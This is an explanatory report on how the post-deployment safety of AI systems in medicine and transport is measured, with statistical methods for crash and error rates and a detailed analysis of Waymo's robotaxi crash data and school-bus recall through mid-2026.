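# How the safety of AI systems in medicine and transport changes after deployment

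## How safety over time is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work in medicine and transport where a mistake can injure someone. Robotaxis, which engineers class as Level 4 automation, carry passengers without a human driver within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. Level 2 systems, which private owners buy with their cars, steer and brake while a human supervises at all times. Hospital software warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and other programs mark suspicious areas on mammograms, live colonoscopy video and photographs of the retina.

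Developers test AI systems for medicine and transport before release, but their safety can change afterwards. Engineers update the software, operators introduce it in new cities and hospitals, and the people who work with it change their habits. The rate of errors or accidents may fall, stay level or rise, and the only way to find out is to track it while the system is in use. Most of the tools for doing this come from epidemiology and road-safety research, and they are simple but easy to misuse.

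### Rates and exposure

A count of accidents alone is poor evidence of whether a system is becoming safer. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the count depends on how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much the system is used, and how readily people notice and report what went wrong. If a fleet's mileage doubles and its crashes increase by half, its crash rate per mile falls by a quarter.

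Dividing the number of events by the exposure gives a rate, which is easier to compare than a count. Exposure is the amount of use over which the events are counted, such as miles driven or patients screened. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats regulatory monitoring and incident reports as ways to detect that something is happening, and reserves stronger comparative claims for studies that adjust for exposure.

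Rates come in two forms, and much confusion about trends comes from using the wrong one. The cumulative rate is all events since launch divided by all exposure since launch. The period rate covers one stretch of time alone. If C1 and M1 are the events and the exposure up to the start of the period, and C2 and M2 the same totals at its end, then

period rate = (C2 − C1) / (M2 − M1).

An invented fleet shows the difference:

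| Miles since launch | Crashes since launch | Cumulative rate (per million miles) | Period rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 20 million | 60 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 30 million | 80 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 40 million | 106 | 2.65 | 2.60 |

The cumulative rate falls in every row, even though the fleet's crash rate did not improve in the third period and rose by 30% in the fourth. The cumulative rate is an average over the whole history, weighted by exposure, so it falls whenever the newest period's rate is below the average of all earlier periods. A high crash rate in the first year raises that average, which makes later periods look better by comparison. The longer the history, the less a recent change affects the cumulative rate.

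Companies often publish only running totals, so outsiders have to subtract one total from another to get the figure for each period. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) does this for Waymo, the robotaxi company, by interpolating between its announced mileage milestones. The method is sound, but it magnifies rounding errors. If the totals are 20 and 22 million miles, each rounded to the nearest million, the distance driven between them could be anywhere from one to three million miles. Late reports also distort the figures. Abraham and colleagues took 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from a public database built on media accounts and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. With delays that long, the latest period will nearly always look better than it was.

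### Chance and rare events

The invented fleet had 26 crashes in its fourth period, up from 20 before over the same distance. Judging whether it really became less safe requires an estimate of how much crash counts vary by chance. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!, where μ is the expected number. The standard deviation is √μ, so a rough 95% interval for a rate based on x observed events is (x ± 1.96√x) ÷ exposure. This approximation works when the expected number of events is above about 30. Below that, an exact interval is better. For 20 crashes in 10 million miles, the exact interval is 1.2 to 3.1 crashes per million miles.

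For two periods of equal exposure, the difference between the event counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. A fall from 40 to 20 is probably real, because chance would seldom produce a difference of 20 when the standard deviation is 7.7. A later rise from 20 to 26 could easily be chance, because the difference is 6 and the standard deviation is 6.8, so it does not prove that safety got worse. A rate has levelled off when it stops falling by more than chance can explain, but with few events, a real fall may be indistinguishable from chance. These calculations also assume that events are independent, which may not be true of cars in a fleet. They run much the same software, so a single fault can cause a cluster of crashes, and the Poisson interval is then too narrow.

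If each of n trials carries a risk p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound on the risk is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. This result is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons who read of operations with a complication rate of zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors and sees no harm in the first 100. By the rule, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

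The best-known use of this reasoning in transport is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It calculates how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no worse than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The number of miles is ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving one mile without a death. With C at 0.95 and R at 1 − 0.0000000109, the answer is 275 million miles. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the fatality rate, gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

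A single death during testing would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a fatality rate similar to the human one to within 20%, and more than 11 billion to show with 80% power that it was 20% safer than human drivers. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release. They also warned that the human rate changes over time, since it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

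*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the RAND model, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This has little effect on the RAND figures, because the 275 million miles comes from an exact binomial formula and the larger distances assume dozens of deaths, enough for the normal distribution to be adequate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, replies that since every car is built with precautions, it is more useful to ask how much the miles add to the confidence engineers already had. But the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. It also mentions later work on how changes to the car or its use affect this reasoning. Such changes are a serious problem for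 systems with regular software updates, because the earlier miles were driven by partly different software.

Differences in the rate of less severe crashes can be detected with far less driving. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far a fleet with half the human crash rate would have to drive before the difference would probably be statistically significant. The distance is 6.4 million miles for police-reported crashes, about 15 million for crashes with any injury, 240 million for suspected serious injuries and 1.45 billion for fatal crashes. Evidence about minor crashes therefore arrives years before evidence about deaths, but it is a weak basis for inferring the rate of fatal crashes, because minor and fatal crashes often have different causes.

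### The human benchmark

A falling rate shows improvement, but comparing the system with people requires a human benchmark, the rate at which people doing the same task in the same places have the same kind of event. In medicine, the benchmark may be the performance of doctors who read the same images. For road vehicles, researchers calculate it from insurance claims, studies of ordinary cars fitted with recording instruments, or, most often, police reports and government estimates of mileage.

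Scanlon and colleagues calculated human crash rates from American data for 2022. They included only cars and light trucks on surface streets, because robotaxis did not yet carry the public on highways. Both choices affected the result. The human crash rate on surface streets was 19% higher than on all roads together. Location also mattered. The adjusted rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was more than three times the national average, so a fleet there that matched the national average would have less than a third of the local human rate.

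They also corrected an error in several earlier comparisons, which had divided the number of human crashes by miles driven and so made human drivers look much safer than they are. An automated fleet's crash rate is based on how many times its vehicles crash, so the human rate must also be based on crashed vehicles, and most crashes involve more than one. In 2022 the police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which makes the correct human rate 78% higher.

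Differences in reporting thresholds distort comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers the most. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. In 2024, any property damage was enough to require a report. Human drivers have no such duty. The damage threshold for a police report is $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California, while in Pennsylvania a vehicle must need towing. Many drivers whose crashes meet the threshold never call the police. One estimate used by Scanlon and colleagues is that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Another estimate for damage-only crashes is 84%.

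The corrections raise the human benchmark from 4.10 crashed vehicles per million miles, based on police reports alone, to 8.94 with the milder correction and 19.8 with the stronger one. All three figures describe the same American drivers on the same streets in the same year. An automated fleet with 6 reported crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 46% higher than the lowest human figure and 70% lower than the highest.

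Waymo employees wrote that benchmark, and most of their corrections raise the human rate, which helps Waymo in any comparison. This is a reason to check the corrections but hardly one to drop them, since a vehicle-level rate is the right measure whoever computes it. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for such studies, offers some reassurance because its contributors included the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, several universities and two insurers, as well as Waymo and its then rival Cruise. It recommends matching place, road and vehicle type, publishing confidence intervals and, where doubt remains, leaning towards underestimating the automated system's safety.

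Comparing only crashes that are reliably recorded for both automated vehicles and human drivers, such as those with a deployed airbag or a serious injury, is safer than correcting for missing reports. Towing is a misleading marker of severity because a human's car is towed when it can no longer drive, whereas a robotaxi may be towed because a light knock has disabled a sensor. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in the federal files in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, backing crashes made up ten times the share that they do among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the sample contained no backing crashes.

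Empty cars also distort the comparison. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a vehicle with no passenger, so there were fewer people to injure. Among the more severe crashes, this accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that caused injury. Jang's study is a single-author preprint that used a language model to classify the crash narratives, but the towing and occupancy figures come from fields that the companies filled in themselves.

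A constant bias distorts a trend over time less than a changing one. If a company always reports every scratch, its crash rate will be too high throughout, but the direction of the trend will still be correct. If the regulator raises the reporting threshold partway through, the rate drops immediately even though nothing has changed on the road. Moving the fleet to easier roads also lowers the rate without making the system safer. The benchmark therefore has to match the roads the fleet drives on, and Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since extended theirs to freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

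### Tests and alarms

A medical test can miss true cases or flag non-cases, so a single error rate is not enough to describe it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Most systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold for an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms.

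A nurse who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is that the patient is ill. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 patients. At a prevalence of 10%, it flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are well, so 80 of 170 alarms (47%) are right. At a prevalence of 5%, it flags 40 of the 50 who are ill and 95 of the 950 who are well, so only 40 of 135 alarms (30%) are right.

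If a hospital starts using a model in a ward with fewer sick patients, a smaller share of its alarms will be correct, and the hospital may conclude that the software has deteriorated even though the model has not changed. In an epidemic, a larger share of the alarms will be correct, and the hospital can just as easily conclude that the model has improved. Monitoring a clinical model therefore requires following up the patients it did not flag as well as counting correct alarms. Without that follow-up, nobody can calculate the model's sensitivity, which is the share of sick patients it flags.

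### Where failures come from

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it processes in use. It takes three forms, each needing a different fix. The inputs may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a robotaxi first drives in snow. The prevalence of a disease may change while the disease looks the same in each patient, as in the previous example. Or the relation between input and outcome may change, as when a better treatment lowers the risk of death for patients with the same blood pressure and temperature. A model that predicts risks will then show calibration drift, in which the predicted risks move away from the observed frequencies. For example, of 100 patients to whom the model assigns a 20% risk, perhaps only 10 now fall ill. Successful alarms can also cause calibration drift, because when doctors treat a patient in time to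 prevent the illness, the record shows a false alarm.

Failures can also come from the people who work with a system. Automation complacency means that a supervisor watches a usually reliable system less closely than the task needs, which can cancel out an engineering gain. For example, if a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches nine in ten, one error gets through every 10,000 hours. If engineers then make the system four times as reliable, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half the errors, one gets through every 8,000 hours. Automation bias means that a person follows the system's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, as when a radiologist dismisses a visible lump because the software did not mark it. Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after a period of working with a system. The loss doesn't show while the system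 is running, so researchers can measure it only by taking the system away.

Data quality is the completeness, accuracy and readability of the inputs and labels a system depends on. A model that handles good records well can still fail on a blurred photograph of the retina or a blood result entered under the wrong patient. Poor data quality overlaps with distribution shift, since a clinic with a worse camera has both problems, but the remedies differ. Retraining may help a model with a new kind of patient, but it can't recover detail that the camera never captured. Bad labels in the training data teach the model wrong answers, and in the follow-up data they distort the error rate used to judge it.

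## Waymo's crash rate from 2020 to 2026

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. The public could first hail its driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, and later Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles with no human driver in the car.

Waymo is the best-documented case of an AI system whose safety outsiders can follow after release, because it publishes its mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. Without mileage data, outsiders cannot calculate comparable crash rates for its competitors.

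### The published results

In the first million rider-only miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a police report. Two collisions are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles. The first proper comparison with human drivers came at 7.1 million miles. According to Jang's summary, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), who work for Waymo, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark.

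Waymo (2024) then opened a public data page, which first covered 22 million miles driven up to June 2024. Over those miles, Waymo's rate was below the human benchmark by 73% for injury crashes, 84% for crashes that deployed an airbag and 48% for police-reported crashes. A second paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and sorted the crashes into 11 types. In the data release that runs to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77.

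The reduction in injury crashes went from 80% to 73% and then to 82%, but the method changed along the way, so these figures can't be read as a decline followed by a recovery. In its October 2024 release, Waymo started to count injuries of unknown severity, which added crashes to its own total, and to adjust the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive (Waymo, 2025). The releases from 2025 onwards are much easier to compare with each other.

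Waymo also stopped showing police-reported crashes on the page in June 2025. It says that California police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which makes cities hard to compare. That may well be right, but Waymo's advantage over human drivers was also smallest for police-reported crashes. Readers now have to download a file to see those figures.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

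Waymo starts from the police-reported crash rates that Scanlon and colleagues calculated for human drivers on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It then makes two adjustments that matter for the result.

The first is for location. Crash rates are usually higher in dense districts, and a taxi fleet goes where the customers are. Waymo divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of its own miles driven there:

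adjusted benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in cell i × human crash rate in cell i).

If the fleet drives 70% of its miles in a district with 6 crashes per million miles and 30% in one with 2, its benchmark is 4.8, even if residents drive equally in both and average 4. The method cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is somewhat inaccurate for a fleet that does more or less night driving than the public.

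The second adjustment is for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. An estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. In Los Angeles, the reduction would shrink from 65% to about 49%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit each city. But its reduction against the airbag benchmark, which has no such correction, is also 82%, so the correction is unlikely to account for most of the result.

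Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is why the reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. A change in the mix of cities can therefore change the overall reduction without any change in how the cars drive.

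### Rates for each period

All the figures so far are cumulative, which hides recent changes. Waymo doesn't publish rates for each quarter, but successive releases contain enough information to calculate them. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 82.12%. The benchmark must then be 841 ÷ 0.8212, or 1,024 crashes, which leaves 183 for Waymo. As a check, multiplying each city's rate by its mileage and rounding gives 52 crashes in Phoenix, 55 in San Francisco, 58 in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta, which also adds up to 183.

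The same calculation gives 94 injury crashes over 127.2 million miles in Waymo's release for September 2025, 122 over 170.7 million in the one for December 2025, and 156 over 220.6 million in the one for March 2026. The rate for each period is the increase in crashes divided by the increase in miles since the previous release. All rates are per million miles, and the table's intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals.

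| Period | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Injury rate (interval) | Airbag crashes | Airbag rate (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 (0.60–0.90) | 39 | 0.31 (0.22–0.42) |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 (0.43–0.93) | 9 | 0.21 (0.09–0.39) |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 | 34 | 0.68 (0.47–0.95) | 18 | 0.36 (0.21–0.57) |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 | 27 | 0.53 (0.35–0.77) | 14 | 0.28 (0.15–0.46) |

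The row for early 2026 includes all 5.4 million miles driven in Atlanta up to March, along with 5 injury crashes there, because Waymo added the city to its totals in that quarter's release. The corrected rate for the quarter, without Atlanta, is about 0.65. Waymo also sometimes revises old cases, so a crash added to the total in one quarter may have happened earlier.

The injury rate for April to June 2026 is the lowest in the table, but it is weak evidence of progress. Crashes fell from 34 to 27 over nearly the same distance, and this difference of 7 is smaller than the standard deviation expected from chance alone, about 7.8. Pooling the last three periods gives slightly stronger evidence. They contain 89 crashes in 144.2 million miles, or 0.62 per million, which is 16% below the rate up to September 2025. If the true rate had never changed, a gap at least that large would still occur about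 one time in five.

How much driving would settle the question? For two periods of equal length with true rates r1 and r2, the mileage that each needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference is roughly

miles per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r1 + r2) ÷ (r1 − r2)².

Detecting a difference between rates of 0.7 and 0.5 per million miles takes 235 million miles in each period. When Waymo published the December 2025 figures, it was driving a little over 4 million miles a week, so each period would last more than a year. A halving from 0.7 to 0.35 would show much sooner, after about 67 million miles in each period. The data are therefore enough to make a sudden halving or doubling unlikely, but they can't yet distinguish a level rate from one that is slowly falling.

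Another reason not to read much into the latest quarter is that Waymo did not improve relative to the human benchmark. Human drivers covering Waymo's miles would have had about 161 injury crashes in the last quarter of 2025, 197 in the first quarter of 2026 and 161 in the second. Waymo's crashes were 17% of that benchmark in all three quarters. Its crash rate fell in the second quarter, but the benchmark fell by about as much.

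In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 34 injury crashes in 38.8 million miles up to September 2025 and 21 in the next 43.6 million, so the rate fell from 0.88 to 0.48 per million miles. On its own, that drop would be statistically significant. The implied human benchmark also fell, from 7.9 for the older miles to about 5.6 for the newer ones. If the fleet has moved into safer parts of the Bay Area, safer streets explain much of the drop in Waymo's rate. However, the implied benchmarks for San Francisco and Phoenix fall so abruptly in the second quarter of 2026 that Waymo may have revised its human data. In that case, subtracting the earlier figures from the later ones mixes an old benchmark with a new one.

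### Airbags and serious injuries

The series for airbag crashes goes back one release further. The newsletter Understanding AI reported Waymo's figures through June 2025 as 34 airbag crashes in 96 million miles, or 0.35 per million miles, compared with 159 crashes expected of human drivers. Subtracting Waymo's figures from the next release's totals leaves 5 crashes in the 31.2 million miles of the following quarter, or 0.16 per million.

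A worked example in the questions and answers on Waymo's data page contradicts this, giving the same 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles. Both figures can be right only if the fleet had no airbag crashes in the roughly 25 million miles between the two dates. Even at a rate of 0.3 per million miles, seven or eight would be expected, and the chance of none would be less than one in a thousand. The figure for 96 million miles fits the later releases and the 79% reduction that Waymo announced at the time, so the example probably pairs a newer crash count with an older mileage and is best left out of the series.

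The airbag rate was 0.35 up to June 2025, 0.19 in the second half of 2025 and 0.32 in the first half of 2026. The last two rates are based on counts of 14 and 32, and after allowing for the extra mileage, chance could produce a gap of this size, so the rise is not good evidence that the cars got worse. As with injuries, the rate may be flat.

Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious or fatal injury by September 2025, and still three in each release since. Waymo therefore recorded no new ones over the next 144 million miles, compared with about 28 expected at the human benchmark rate. By the rule of three, the true rate in that period is probably below 0.021 per million miles, around a ninth of the human rate. The cars are very likely much safer than human drivers by this measure, but this doesn't show that they became safer over time. If their rate had been constant, all three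 crashes would fall in the first 127 million miles about one time in ten.

The count may also be incomplete. Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports, which it requests as public records, and it marks the severity as unknown until a report arrives.

### The crashes that remain

The table breaks down injury crashes by type to show where Waymo improves most on the benchmark. For each type, it gives the number the benchmark predicts over 271.3 million miles and the number Waymo's cars had.

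| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
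| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |

These rows add up to 167 crashes, so Waymo's list leaves out about 16. Human drivers have by far the most injury crashes at intersections, a type Waymo has nearly eliminated. Waymo already reported a 96% reduction in intersection crashes at 56.7 million miles. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen much less and now make up about half of the remaining crashes.

Jang examined front-to-rear crashes involving driverless vehicles, most of them Waymo's, in federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, and compared how often these vehicles hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. For the driverless vehicles, the ratio of the first number to the second was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about eight crashes in which they were hit from behind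 for every one in which they hit the vehicle ahead.

If that ratio also holds for Waymo's injury crashes up to 2026, another driver hit the Waymo from behind in about 78 of the 88 front-to-rear crashes. The benchmark of 169 counts both vehicles in each human crash, so average human drivers covering the same distance would be hit from behind about 84 times, only slightly more than Waymo's 78. The 48% reduction is therefore about what one would expect if Waymo's cars almost never hit the vehicle ahead and were hit from behind about as often as human drivers.

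This suggests that other drivers limit how far Waymo's crash rate can fall. Those 78 crashes come to 0.29 per million miles, over 40% of the current injury rate, and would remain even if the Waymo drove better in every other situation. The figures for each period are consistent with this, as the rate of front-to-rear injury crashes was 0.35 per million miles up to September 2025 and then 0.30, 0.32 and 0.30 in the next three quarters. The airbag data are also consistent with it, since an airbag opened in the Waymo itself in only about 13 of the 80 airbag crashes.

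The floor is probably not completely fixed, because the way a car drives has some effect on how often others run into it. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Jang finds no sign of this, because driverless cars were stationary in 52% of the crashes in which they were hit from behind, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. But hard braking could also explain the lower figure, since more cars would be hit while still slowing down, so the data leave the question open. Smoother braking might lower the rate further, and so would automatic emergency braking in the cars behind.

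Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from several months in 2025 and judged that Waymo was most clearly at fault in one where a wheel came off, which is a mechanical failure. The crash rate is a poor measure of some of the failures that led to Waymo's recalls, such as illegally passing stopped school buses, because most of them injured nobody.

### The IIHS study and the insurance claims

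Almost all the evidence so far comes from Waymo or from data it supplied. The most important outside check is a July 2026 IIHS study led by Eric Teoh. It covers crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others. The researchers deleted hundreds of duplicate records. They then removed about a quarter of the reported crashes because the incident happened off public roads, the automation was switched off, or there was no real collision.

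This left 736 crashes. The researchers read each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged 159 crashes (22%) reportable. Waymo had 89 of these, including 64 with no human driver in the car.

Those 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles represent a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. The reduction could be between about 59% and 75%, allowing only for chance in Waymo's count. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, although a different team produced it using a different method.

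The results by city are less uniform. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin. The Austin increase means very little because service there had only just begun in 2024 and the sample was small. In San Francisco, Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The IIHS figure of 35% also includes crashes that only damaged property, but the gap is still wide. Police records in California are incomplete, according to Waymo, which would explain part of the gap, since missing reports make human drivers look safer. But this may not explain why the reduction was about twice as large in Los Angeles, which is also in California.

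The weakest step in the study is the judgement about which crashes a person would report. According to Jang, the police were involved in 16% of the crashes that IIHS classed as non-reportable. That would be about 90 crashes across all operators, which is large compared with the 159 that the study counted. Including them would make the automated cars look worse. An error in the other direction partly offsets this, because the study compares every Waymo crash that should be reported with only the human crashes that were reported.

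IIHS isn't entirely independent of Waymo either, since it relied on Waymo's mileage figures and Teoh had worked with Waymo employees on the RAVE checklist. Still, its researchers have no obvious reason to favour the company, and they openly criticised the federal data. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

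Insurance claims provide a check independent of police reports and the federal database. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same postal areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports nine property damage claims over 25.3 million miles, a rate 88% below that of human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, a rate 92% below.

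The 92% reduction is imprecise because it is based on only two injury claims. At the human rate, there would have been about 25 claims over that distance. The exact confidence interval for a count of two is 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be as low as 71%. An earlier version of the study, covering 3.8 million miles, found no injury claims and 76% fewer property claims. Both versions show a large advantage for Waymo, but they were too small and covered too little time to show a trend.

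### Objections to the comparison

A common objection is that many of Waymo's crashes involve empty cars, which lowers the injury count. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. The reply is fairly convincing because empty cars may exaggerate the reduction in injury crashes, but they can't explain why airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction.

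Critics also question which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, as well as people in old cars with few safety features. A careful person deciding whether to take a Waymo would want to know how it compares with a sober driver in a modern car. Waymo answers that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety. It adds that a sober benchmark is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober or drunk. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims, only slightly smaller than against all cars. No equally good comparison exists for sober drivers or professional taxi drivers.

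Waymo's cars drive in a narrower range of conditions than human drivers do. They keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks they are "likely quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only in the places where they may operate today. Waymo's benchmark comes from the same counties, which have mild weather, so the comparison is fair for those conditions. It doesn't measure how the cars would perform in snow, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to publish a comparison for freeways.

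Waymo publishes no separate fatality rate because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful one. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona, and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

### Counts without mileage in Los Angeles

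Waymo's record looks different when judged only by the number of crashes. According to the same newspaper article, Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and another 186 in 2026 by the time the article appeared. Over 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and 82 of them happened while the Waymo was stopped.

Waymo's mileage in Los Angeles also grew quickly, so the crash rate may have held steady or fallen even as the count grew. EVMagz gives a total of 16.5 million miles there by June 2025, and Waymo's own figures are 37.9 million by December 2025 and 67.1 million by June 2026. The cars therefore drove between 21.4 and 37.9 million miles in the city in 2025, which puts that year's rate between 5.8 and 10.2 reported crashes per million miles. In 2026 they drove 29.2 million miles by the end of June, so 186 crashes means a rate of at most 6.4.

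The article puts Waymo's reported crashes at about 57 per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026, a nearly tenfold drop. Some of this drop may come from a change in reporting rules. In June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and Waymo warns that its counts of minor crashes before and after that change are not comparable. The rule for injury crashes stayed the same. In Los Angeles, Waymo's injury rate was 0.90 per million miles up to September 2025 and 0.84 over the following nine months.

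## Robotaxi failures at school buses, closed lanes and after a collision

Waymo's injury crash rate was at its lowest from April to June 2026. In those months, its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, one entered a flooded road in San Antonio, and another pulled away while a police officer was holding traffic at an intersection. Waymo mentions a collision only in the intersection case, so the others hardly affected its crash rate.

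A car that drives past a school bus while children are crossing is dangerous even if it hits nobody. These failures become public through bus cameras, complaints, official investigations and recalls. In a software recall, a company formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and fixes it by changing the software. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can install the change itself, and it has often done so before filing the notice.

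### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta reached a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and down its far side, close to students getting off. This account comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's investigation. A local television station had broadcast video of the incident. NHTSA thought earlier cases were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

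In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software update dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. After the update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, this feature began to make cars waiting at school buses sometimes drive on, because the software calculated that they were in the way.

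Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. They installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. In the filing, Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

Most of the known cases come from Austin. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, reports that the school district had documented 19 by 24 November. In one of them, according to The Robot Report's account of a letter from the district, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software. Some of the cars may still have been running the old version,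 which weakens these five cases as evidence against the fix.

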